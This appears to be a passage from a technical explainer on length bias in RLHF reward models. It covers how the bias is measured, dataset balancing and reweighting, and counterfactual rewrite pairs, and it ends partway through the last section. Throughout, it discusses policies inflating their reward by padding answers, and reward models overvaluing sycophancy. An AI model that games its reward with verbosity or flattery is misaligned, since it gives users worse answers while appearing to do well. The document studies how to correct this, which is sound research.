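# Correcting length bias in reward models through preference data, length penalties and post-hoc calibration

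## What length bias in a reward model is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model to give answers that people like. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give any prompt and answer a single score. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Length bias is the part of a reward model's preference for longer answers that their quality does not justify. The bias can also be towards answers that are too short. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives a typical definition of length bias as high scores for long responses regardless of how helpful they are, and counts length in characters. Other work counts tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

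Length bias matters more when a policy is trained against the reward model than when the reward model only grades finished answers. Training runs for a hundred steps or more, and adding sentences is one of the easiest ways for the policy to raise a score that increases with length.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first answer wins:

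$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A gap of 1 means the first answer should win 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra linear layer that outputs a number, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

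over the dataset. This loss contains no information about *why* the chosen answer won. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs, and the model cannot yet tell good answers from bad. It can still lower its loss by giving every longer answer a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Length is trivially easy to read off a text and quality isn't, so the shortcut is available from the start of training.

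The policy then trains on the scores, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, normally one that has already learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's answers become improbable under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. The objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as the basis of their analysis:

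$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

GRPO, a newer algorithm, also trains on scores but compares each answer's score with those of other answers sampled for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs. It still has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which can also become biased towards length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets whose chosen answers were on average only about 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones. The resulting policies wrote answers that were on average twice as long as those in the data.

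### Reward as quality plus a length term

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, wrote the problem down in a form that fits nearly every correction. The score is a sum of the reward the answer deserves and a bias that depends only on its length $|y|$:

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Putting this into the exact solution above shows what training does with the bias. The policy's probability for an answer picks up an extra factor of $\exp(b(|y|)/\beta)$. If $b$ adds a mere 0.001 per token and $\beta$ is 0.04, an answer 100 tokens longer than another of equal merit gains a factor of $e^{2.5}$, about 12, relative to the starting model. (The slope is made up for illustration, and real PPO runs stop well short of the optimum.)

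A developer can act on $b$ at three points. They can choose or rewrite the preference pairs so that length no longer predicts the label, which makes the reward model less likely to learn $b$. They can add a length penalty that subtracts a guess at $b$ from the reward while the policy learns. Or they can estimate $b$ from a trained reward model's outputs or internal activations and remove it from the score without retraining. Some methods instead change how the reward model trains. In *Loose lips sink ships*, for example, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small second model alongside the main one to absorb the length signal, then discarded the small one.

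To estimate $b$ from scores alone, Huang and colleagues assume that the deserved reward is unrelated to length, meaning that answers of one length are on average no better than answers of another. They also need enough answers at each length and a $b$ that changes slowly with length. These two conditions are mild, but the assumption that quality is unrelated to length is strong, and how much of the length preference a correction should remove depends on whether it holds.

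### How a small tilt in the labels became a large one in the scores

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) defined the problem that most later work addresses. They trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B, a small open model of that year, on three public datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. From Stack, they took 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions and used upvotes to label the chosen answer in each pair. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of assistant dialogues, generated and labeled synthetically by prompting a language model for better and worse answers.

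Their simplest test was the length heuristic: always pick the longer answer, and see how often the label agrees.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the length heuristic | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
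| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The labels lean only mildly towards long answers, yet the scores follow length closely. WebGPT has both the weakest lean and the strongest correlation. This is partly because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores is associated with length, not how many reward points length adds. A correlation of 0.72 corresponds to roughly half the variance among answers to the same prompt. The WebGPT reward model beat the length heuristic by less than six points, so it had not learned much else. Even a small length bonus dominates the variation in scores when little else affects them.

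To find the cause of length bias, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over five epochs (passes through the data). Most gaps stayed near zero, meaning that the model never learned much from those pairs. Where the gap became large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, both when this matched the label and when it did not. They suggest that a small number of easy, length-biased examples has an outsized effect on what the model learns. They did not prove this, but it fits the pattern and would explain why strong correlations with length survived on RLCD even after they balanced the pairs by length. A larger model did not seem to solve the problem either, since reward models trained from a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 were only slightly more accurate.

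To separate the effect of length from other improvements under PPO, the team sorted the answers of the SFT model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, compared average rewards within each bucket, and averaged the differences, weighting each bucket by its size. The result is the non-length reward gain. On WebGPT it was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, or about 2%. That figure is not very reliable, because PPO had lengthened the answers so much that the two sets of buckets barely overlapped. A run with a KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together and gave 15.1% on WebGPT and 19.1% on RLCD, which still supports the conclusion that most of the reward gain came from length. Stack's share was higher, perhaps partly because its SFT answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

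Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with the reward $1 - \left|\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1\right|$ instead of a learned reward model. This reward depends only on the answer's length and is highest at a target length $L$. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

The judges were themselves language models with a known bias toward long answers. Singhal and colleagues partly addressed this by also sampling eight answers from the SFT model for each prompt and keeping the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-only policy's but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, so the judges were responding to something besides length. On Stack, however, this method worked nearly as well as PPO. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run also cut its win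 rate, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Some of the extra length may have been useful if, as they suspect, the penalty blocks repetitive padding, to which the starting model assigns low probability, and leaves the policy to get longer by being more descriptive.

### Why length is not purely spurious

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of content in the answer, which tends to rise with word count, but not always. They measured it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer can't be predicted from the prompt.

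The experiments varied one component while holding the other roughly constant, and a version of GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. An answer pasted three times, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Answers stuffed with broad, unrelated detail also lost. With prompts for thorough coverage, detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. The judge therefore favoured longer answers mostly when they contained more information. Hu and colleagues tested language-model judges, not reward models, and a 7B reward model that barely beats the length heuristic may well be worse than GPT-4 at distinguishing length from information.

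The sign of the correlation between reward and length also depends on what annotators were asked to judge. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the better answer is the safer one, which for a harmful request is often a short refusal. The model's scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, and training against it with PPO did not lengthen the answers.

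Both results cast doubt on the assumption that deserved reward is independent of length, and they make it unlikely that one slope suits all prompts, but neither justifies the full length preference of a typical reward model. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone cannot fully identify which part of a feature like length is spurious. A correction that drives the correlation between reward and length to zero may therefore remove real information along with the bias, and one that makes the reward model favour short answers over better ones has overcorrected.

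### The measures

The correlation between answer length and reward score is the easiest measure to compute, since it needs only answers and their scores. It can be pooled across all prompts or computed within each prompt. Huang and colleagues computed the pooled correlation for the reward models they tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs, and found a mean absolute value of 0.293. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, while Singhal and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which measures linear association. The within-prompt correlation compares several answers to the same prompt and is then averaged over prompts. Only this version matches how scores are used in training and selection, because a policy can change its answer but not the prompt.

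Pooled and within-prompt correlations between reward and length can differ a lot, because the pooled figure also includes differences between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found a mean absolute pooled correlation of 0.316 over five reward models on prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a within-prompt correlation of 0.10, also with five reward models and AlpacaEval prompts.

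A correlation between length and score cannot show whether longer answers deserve their higher scores, so Fein and colleagues built a test that holds correctness fixed. For questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They then measured how often a reward model scores the concise correct answer above the incorrect one, and how often it does so for the padded version. An unbiased model should do equally well on both. All five models showed a significant gap. An older one built on DeBERTa, a 2020-era language model, performed at chance with concise answers and much better with padded ones. Several newer models, trained on data that their developers had curated to reduce the preference for verbosity, had the opposite bias and sometimes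 scored the incorrect answer above the padded correct one.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, appears biased in opposite directions on two measures. Its reward had a positive pooled correlation with length (0.267) on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, yet it is one of the models that penalise padding in maths. A correction that aims for zero correlation would push it towards shorter answers, while one that aims to close the maths gap would push it towards longer ones. Fein and colleagues treat the second target as the right one for tasks where correctness can be checked, but open-ended writing has no equally clean test.

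Gameability, one of two further measures that apply to whole sets of answers, is the extent to which a model can win more comparisons just by changing its verbosity. Huang and colleagues prompted five language models to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and concisely, then computed the normalised variance of each model's three win rates. Eight of the ten top-ranked reward models they examined in August 2024 were highly gameable by this measure.

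*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length after the judging. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The adjusted rate is the average prediction with the length term removed. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. However, it corrects only the judge's bias, so a policy with a good length-controlled win rate may still have trained on a biased reward.

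### How a test set's length balance distorts accuracy

Papers most often use accuracy to report how much a correction worsens a reward model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, and it depends heavily on which answers in the test set are longer.

Suppose that, without the length term in a reward model's score, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's is +3, +1, +1 or −1, each in a quarter of pairs. Based on quality alone, the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If the longer answer in every pair then gets a bonus of 2, the gaps become +5, +3, +3 and +1 when the chosen answer is longer, and the model ranks all of those pairs correctly. When the chosen answer is shorter, the gaps become +1, −1, −1 and −3, and the model ranks only 25% correctly.

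| Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy with the length bonus | Accuracy with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 75% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 40% | 75% |

The correction is the same in every row, but it appears to lower the score by ten points on the first test set and raise it by 35 on the last. It breaks even on a set where the longer answer wins two-thirds of the time. A benchmark full of harmful requests, where short refusals tend to win, would be near the bottom of the table.

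The ten points in the top row are a real loss only if the longer answers there were better. If annotators favored them out of habit, the biased model was only reproducing that habit. Even if length was useful evidence for ranking those pairs, rewarding it is a poor way to train a policy, because the policy can write longer answers without the content that made the original ones better.

Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair at least prevents their proportions in the test set from affecting the result. In the example, removing length changes the two accuracies from 100% and 25% to 75% each on all three test sets.

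## Balancing preference pairs by length

Length balance matters in training data as well as in test sets, because a reward model can learn to favour length itself if the chosen answers tend to be longer. Length balancing is meant to prevent this. The developer discards pairs until, at each size of length difference, the chosen answer is the shorter one as often as the longer one, and then trains the reward model as usual.

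### The procedure

Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets in bins 10 tokens wide. The steps are:

1. For each pair, compute the length difference $\Delta = |y_w| - |y_l|$, which is positive if the chosen answer is longer.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by $\Delta$.
3. Match each positive bin with its negative counterpart, for example +11 to +20 with −11 to −20.
4. Discard pairs from the fuller bin until both hold the same number.

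Pairs whose two answers are equally long contain no information about length preference, so they can stay. Suppose a made-up dataset has 1,000 pairs, the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and no two answers differ in length by more than 50 tokens.

| Length difference (tokens) | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Pairs kept | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 130 | 120 | 240 | 10 |
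| 11–20 | 130 | 100 | 200 | 30 |
| 21–30 | 120 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| 31–40 | 110 | 60 | 120 | 50 |
| 41–50 | 110 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 800 | 200 |

Balancing removes a fifth of the data in this example. If the length heuristic has accuracy $p$ and longer answers win more often at every size of length difference, the share lost is $2p - 1$. If shorter answers win more often at some sizes, the loss is larger, because those bins lose pairs too. Given the heuristic's accuracy on the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the minimum loss is about 11% on WebGPT, 19% on Stack and 26% on RLCD. Most of the loss falls on pairs with large length differences. In the example, the bin with the smallest differences loses 4% of its pairs, and the bin with the largest loses 47%.

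Discarding 200 random pairs from the 600 with a longer chosen answer, regardless of bin, would be simpler but would leave some length bias. There would be 400 pairs of each kind, but the longer answer would be the chosen one in only 42% of the pairs that differ by up to 10 tokens and in 65% of those that differ by more than 40. A reward model could still lower its loss by favouring much longer answers, and a policy trained with it could then raise its reward by writing them.

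Matching by size prevents this. Suppose a reward model looked only at length, so that the gap between the two scores was some function $g(\Delta)$ with $g(-\Delta) = -g(\Delta)$. In balanced data, $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ are equally common, so the average loss at that size is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(g(\Delta)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(-g(\Delta)\big)$$

The loss is lowest at $g(\Delta) = 0$, so any preference for longer or shorter answers raises it, unless that preference helps the model in some other way.

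Length can still help a reward model predict preferences after balancing, because the balance may hold only on average. Suppose people prefer longer answers to factual questions and shorter answers to harmful requests. The counts can cancel out, but a reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt and learn a separate length preference for each. Similarly, 50 extra tokens may be worth more in a short answer than in a long one. If the longer answer tends to win when both answers are short and lose when both are long, a bonus that levels off with length still lowers the loss. Balancing within each kind of prompt and each range of lengths would address both problems, but finer bins usually discard more pairs and never discard fewer.

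### Reweighting and equal-length pairs

Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding any pairs. In a bin of $n$ pairs, of which $n_+$ have a longer chosen answer and $n_-$ a shorter one, the developer multiplies the loss by $n/(2n_+)$ for each pair in the first group and by $n/(2n_-)$ for each pair in the second. In the largest bin of the example, the 110 pairs with a longer chosen answer get a weight of 0.68 and the other 40 get 1.88, so the two groups have equal total weight. The weighted dataset has an effective sample size of about 930 pairs by a standard measure, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, while subsampling leaves 800.

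Reweighting keeps every pair, which matters most when data is scarce, but that is also when its sensitivity to wrong labels matters most. If the shorter answer won in only two of a bin's 100 pairs, each of those two gets a weight of 25, and one wrong label among them does as much damage as 25 wrong labels at normal weight. Subsampling would keep four pairs from that bin and discard the rest. Capping the weights is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves some imbalance in the most skewed bins.

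A developer who can sample several answers to each prompt can also pair answers of similar length. *Dr. SoW* (2024) does something close to this when building preference pairs to tune a policy. For each prompt, it samples 32 answers and chooses the one with the highest reward. It then applies a length threshold to the others and picks the rejected answer at random from those that remain. This controls the length difference within a pair, but if the reward is biased toward length, the chosen answer can still be one of the longest of the 32.

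Equal-length pairs are also of limited use for training a reward model. When $\Delta = 0$, a length bonus adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, so the pair neither encourages nor discourages the bonus. In a balanced set of unequal pairs, the loss rises whenever the model scores answers higher just for being longer. A reward model could learn to favour length indirectly, for example through lists and headings that tend to appear in long answers, and only unequal pairs would counteract that. Filtering an existing dataset for equal-length pairs also discards data. In the example above, only 250 of the 1,000 pairs differ by 10 tokens or less.

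### What balancing did in 2023

The main published test of subsampling is still by Singhal and colleagues, who used Llama-7B. The table also includes a second experiment, in which they trained only on pairs where the reward model had low confidence. The win rates are against ordinary PPO, so 50% means no change.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| Standard reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
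| Length-balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| **Within-prompt correlation of length and reward** | | | |
| Standard reward model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced pairs | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| **Mean answer length after PPO (tokens)** | | | |
| Standard reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
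| Length-balanced pairs | not reported | 148 | 82 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 | 244 | 97 |
| **Win rate against ordinary PPO** | | | |
| Length-balanced pairs | not reported | 57% | 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 44% | 44% | 50% |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack and barely changed it on RLCD. It lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The worst case was WebGPT, where accuracy fell to 52.6%, below the 55.7% that comes from always picking the longer answer. With about 1,600 test pairs, 52.6% is only about two standard errors above chance.

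Some of the lost accuracy may reflect the test sets, where longer answers also tend to win. Let $p$ be the share of test pairs with a longer chosen answer, and let $A_+$ and $A_-$ be the model's accuracy on those pairs and on the others. Compared with a balanced test set, the imbalance then raises accuracy by

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(A_+ - A_-\right)$$

A model that stops favouring length loses this bonus. If the test pairs lean towards length as much as the datasets do, then in the extreme case where the standard model correctly ranks every pair with a longer chosen answer, the bonus would be 5.0 points on WebGPT and 7.1 points on both Stack and RLCD. The actual drops were 8.9 points on WebGPT, 8.1 on Stack and 6.9 on RLCD. At least about four points of the WebGPT drop therefore need another explanation, and probably more, since few models depend on length that completely. The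 Stack drop could be mostly due to the test set. The test set is a less convincing explanation for the RLCD drop, because the balanced model's scores still followed length and it presumably kept most of its bonus.

Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair would settle this, and more recent work does so. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) treats a drop in accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen answer as a sign that the reward model has stopped using length as a shortcut. A slightly lower overall accuracy therefore need not mean that the model has become less capable. That seems right if accuracy on the other pairs rises, but if it stays flat or falls, the model has got worse.

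The smaller training set is another possible cause, but it can't be the whole story. The low-confidence experiment used only about half of the pairs and still reached 58.8% on WebGPT and 77.2% on RLCD, several points above the balanced models, which had probably lost a much smaller share. (This isn't a clean comparison, because those pairs weren't a random half and the resulting models could still use length. A random subset of the same size as the balanced one would be a better control.)

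The remaining explanation for WebGPT, and the simplest, is that the data contained little besides length that a 7B model could learn. The results on Stack are more encouraging. The balanced model's accuracy there was 2.3 points higher than the length heuristic's, even though the model's scores were almost uncorrelated with length, so it must have learned something else about the answers.

The PPO results follow the same pattern. On Stack, training against the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter even than the SFT model's 203. The judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 257-token answers in 57% of comparisons, which is fairly good evidence of a real improvement because these judges tend to favour long answers. The correlation was only −0.09, which doesn't clearly explain why the answers became so short. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack may have had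 other easy features for the model to learn. On RLCD, answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, compared with 37% for the SFT model.

### Why the bias can survive balancing

RLCD is puzzling because the model learned to favour length even though its labels were balanced. The best available clue comes from a training-dynamics analysis by Singhal and colleagues, in which the longer answer usually had the higher score when the gap between the two scores was large. They left out the first epoch to reduce noise and averaged each pair's gap over the other four. They then grouped the pairs by average gap and computed the accuracy of the length heuristic within each group.

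The two rose together almost linearly. In the vast majority of its confident mistakes, the model favored the longer response. Such mistakes have the strongest effect on training because the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is close to 1 for a large negative gap and close to 0 for a large positive one. Yet after several passes through the data, these corrections still hadn't overcome the preference for length.

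Balancing equalises the number of pairs on each side, but not how much the model learns from each. The model could still learn more from one side in the RLCD data, where the worse answers were generated partly by prompting a language model to be unhelpful. If the short rejected answers are obviously dismissive and the long ones are only slightly worse than the chosen answer, the model will learn quickly from pairs in which the longer answer wins and slowly from the rest. This is only a guess about RLCD, and the analysis covered the original pairs, not the balanced ones.

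If a few easy pairs cause the bias, removing them should help. Singhal and colleagues tested this idea in the low-confidence experiment, which they call confidence-based truncation. They used a trained reward model to compute the average gap for each pair, kept roughly half of the data, and trained a new reward model on it. They tried several ways of choosing that half and reported the one that kept low-confidence pairs. The correlation fell substantially only on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31, and accuracy there fell by more than ten points. On WebGPT the correlation was nearly unchanged. The policy trained with PPO on the new reward model lost to ordinary PPO on two datasets and tied on the third.

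Two further runs suggest that the easy-pairs theory is incomplete. When the team removed the easiest pairs from RLCD, the remaining gaps clustered more tightly around zero, and the dataset looked more like WebGPT, where length bias was strongest. When they instead removed the pairs in the middle and trained on the rest, the overall pattern stayed the same. They conclude that strong length bias may result from reward models failing to learn clear features from most of their data. If so, removing easy pairs can backfire, because it also removes some of the pairs that teach the model about quality.

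Some of the remaining correlation on RLCD may also be legitimate. If a reward model trained on balanced pairs learns to recognise informative answers, its scores for eight new answers to the same prompt will correlate with length even if it doesn't reward length itself, because the informative answers will often be longer. Balancing removes the link between length and the label, but not the link between length and content in answers the model scores later. A correlation of 0.62 is probably too high to explain entirely in this way.

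### Balanced sampling and curated datasets since 2025

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, used a looser form of balancing for a different purpose, which was to choose the best pairs for DPO from datasets that label each pair on one aspect, such as honesty or helpfulness. They trained a small proxy reward model for each aspect and kept the pairs on which the other aspects agreed most strongly with the label. A length-biased proxy would favour pairs whose chosen answer is much longer, passing its bias on to the policy.

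Their sampling splits the pairs for each aspect into two groups, according to whether the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one. If $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the two groups' shares of the data, the share drawn from the first group is

$$\hat{f}_+ = \frac{e^{f_+/\tau}}{e^{f_+/\tau} + e^{f_-/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the sample is. With an original split of 60 to 40, $\tau = 1$ gives about 55 to 45, a very high $\tau$ approaches an even split, and a $\tau$ below about 0.49 makes the sample *more* lopsided than the original data. The method also ignores the size of the length difference, so it has the weakness described above, where the longer answer still wins most of the pairs that differ a lot. But it need not reduce the amount of training data. The proxy models in the main experiments trained on only 30% of the pairs, so both groups usually had more pairs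 than the sample needed.

Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.1% when DPO used the 30% of pairs that the method selected from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings for four aspects, compared with 21.1% when DPO used all of them. It is hard to say how much of this gain came from balancing, because Zhang and colleagues also added a length penalty to the proxy models' training loss. Without either correction, the method selected many more pairs with a much longer chosen answer. In separate pairwise comparisons, the uncorrected version scored slightly lower than the corrected one with 30% of the data (1.19 against 1.24, where 1 is parity with ordinary DPO), but slightly higher with 40% and 50%. They attribute the reversal to the judge's preference for long answers, and report that the corrected version still had the higher length-controlled win rate.

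Another set of runs varied only the strength of the penalty. Qwen2.5-7B won 11.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with the penalty at zero, apparently with balanced sampling still in place, and 13.8% at the best setting. Adding the penalty therefore improved on balanced sampling, at least by this measure, which doesn't adjust for length. None of these comparisons removes only balanced sampling.

Large open preference datasets have improved mostly through more careful labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small set using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The pipeline repeatedly searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. The team filtered most of the data by agreement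 between the original labels, reward models and language-model judges.

Curation like this can reduce length bias, but only indirectly. A careful check may catch cases where an annotator preferred a padded answer to a better short one. The search for difficult pairs may also help, since a model that relies on length will fail where the shorter answer is better. But the search matches pairs by prompt and by the qualities a good answer should have, so it won't necessarily find other pairs with the same length pattern. And if longer answers really are better in most of the remaining pairs, even correct labels will favour longer answers.

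Some datasets balance properties other than length. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how language models use external tools, groups pairs by source and by how strongly one answer is preferred. Its sampling algorithm takes every pair from the smallest group, then draws as evenly as possible from the others. The same algorithm would work with length difference as another grouping variable, though each extra variable leaves fewer pairs per group.

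The Skywork results suggest that good data can greatly reduce style bias without a special training objective. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and tested their models on RM-Bench, whose hard setting pairs a better answer with a worse one written in a more attractive style. An earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.3% in this setting, and the new one of the same size scored 86.5%. RM-Bench tests style in general, so these scores don't measure length bias directly. The gain also depends on the model. The smallest one in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same curated pairs and scored 90.3% in the easy setting but only 54.8% in the hard one.

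These datasets also change how much harm balancing does. In 2023, discarding a tenth of WebGPT removed about 2,000 of its 18,000 training pairs, and the model already learned little from that dataset. Liu and colleagues found that about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of their dataset, were enough to beat the previous best open reward model. A developer with that much data could probably discard a fifth of it to balance lengths with little noticeable effect. It is less clear that they should, since the 8B Skywork model already penalises padded but correct maths answers.

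## Adding counterfactual pairs to the preference data

Length balancing can only use the pairs already in a dataset, and it discards some of them. The other way to break the link between length and the preference label is to add pairs. Most added pairs are counterfactual, meaning that a language model rewrites an existing answer to change one feature while keeping everything else as close to the original as possible. Pairs that differ only in length train the reward model to give no credit for extra words, while those that differ only in quality make it learn from other features because both answers are about the same length.

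### What the pairs look like

The example prompt is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" Each row below pairs a second answer with this 18-word answer: "In autumn, trees stop making chlorophyll, the green pigment, and yellow pigments already in the leaf become visible."

| What changes | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Length, not quality | "Great question! Many people wonder about this. In autumn, trees stop making chlorophyll, the green pigment, and yellow pigments already in the leaf become visible. That is why leaves change colour in autumn." (33 words) | Tie, or the original wins |
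| Quality, not length | "In spring, trees stop making chlorophyll, the yellow pigment, and green pigments already in the leaf become visible." (18 words) | The original wins |
| Relevance | "Hold down the router's reset button for ten seconds, then wait for the lights to come back on." | The original wins |

The labels in the last two rows are easy to defend, but the first row could be labelled in two ways. If the padding does no harm, the pair is a tie, which a Bradley–Terry model can treat as half a win for each answer. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, as in a balanced bin. If the padding wastes the reader's time, the shorter answer should win, but that label has a side effect that a tie doesn't.

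### Biased rewrites of rejected answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the second kind of label. They studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They started from four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on an earlier Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs. The recipe is:

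1. Label both answers in each training pair for the feature.
2. Select pairs in which neither answer has it.
3. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer so that it does. For length, the prompt asks for a longer answer with nothing else changed.
4. Form a new pair in which the original chosen answer beats the rewritten rejected one.
5. For some features, add ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, so that the new data doesn't differ too much from real conversations.
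6. Fine-tune the existing reward model on the result.

For structure and jargon, the team used 750 rewrites and 250 Chatbot Arena examples, sampled to match how often each feature occurs in the training data. For length, they used 1,000 rewrites and no Chatbot Arena examples. The second step also can't have been applied to length exactly as described, because they counted the longer answer in a pair as the biased one, and nearly every pair has a longer answer.

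The test of the models uses 100 questions for each feature, either written for the test or taken from existing collections. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one answer with more of the feature and one with less, and three people compared the two. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the answer with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of the three people. The target for skew is the rate at which people prefer the answer with more of the feature, which need not be 50%.

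Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of the length pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. Fine-tuning lowered the models' rate by 15.2 points, to about 45%, closing a little over half of the gap. Miscalibration on length fell by only 3.4 points, and the confidence interval is far too wide to show an improvement.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | 95% interval | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
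|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. These averages are weak evidence about length, because the improvements on jargon and vagueness together exceeded the net drop in miscalibration, while two of the other features got slightly worse.

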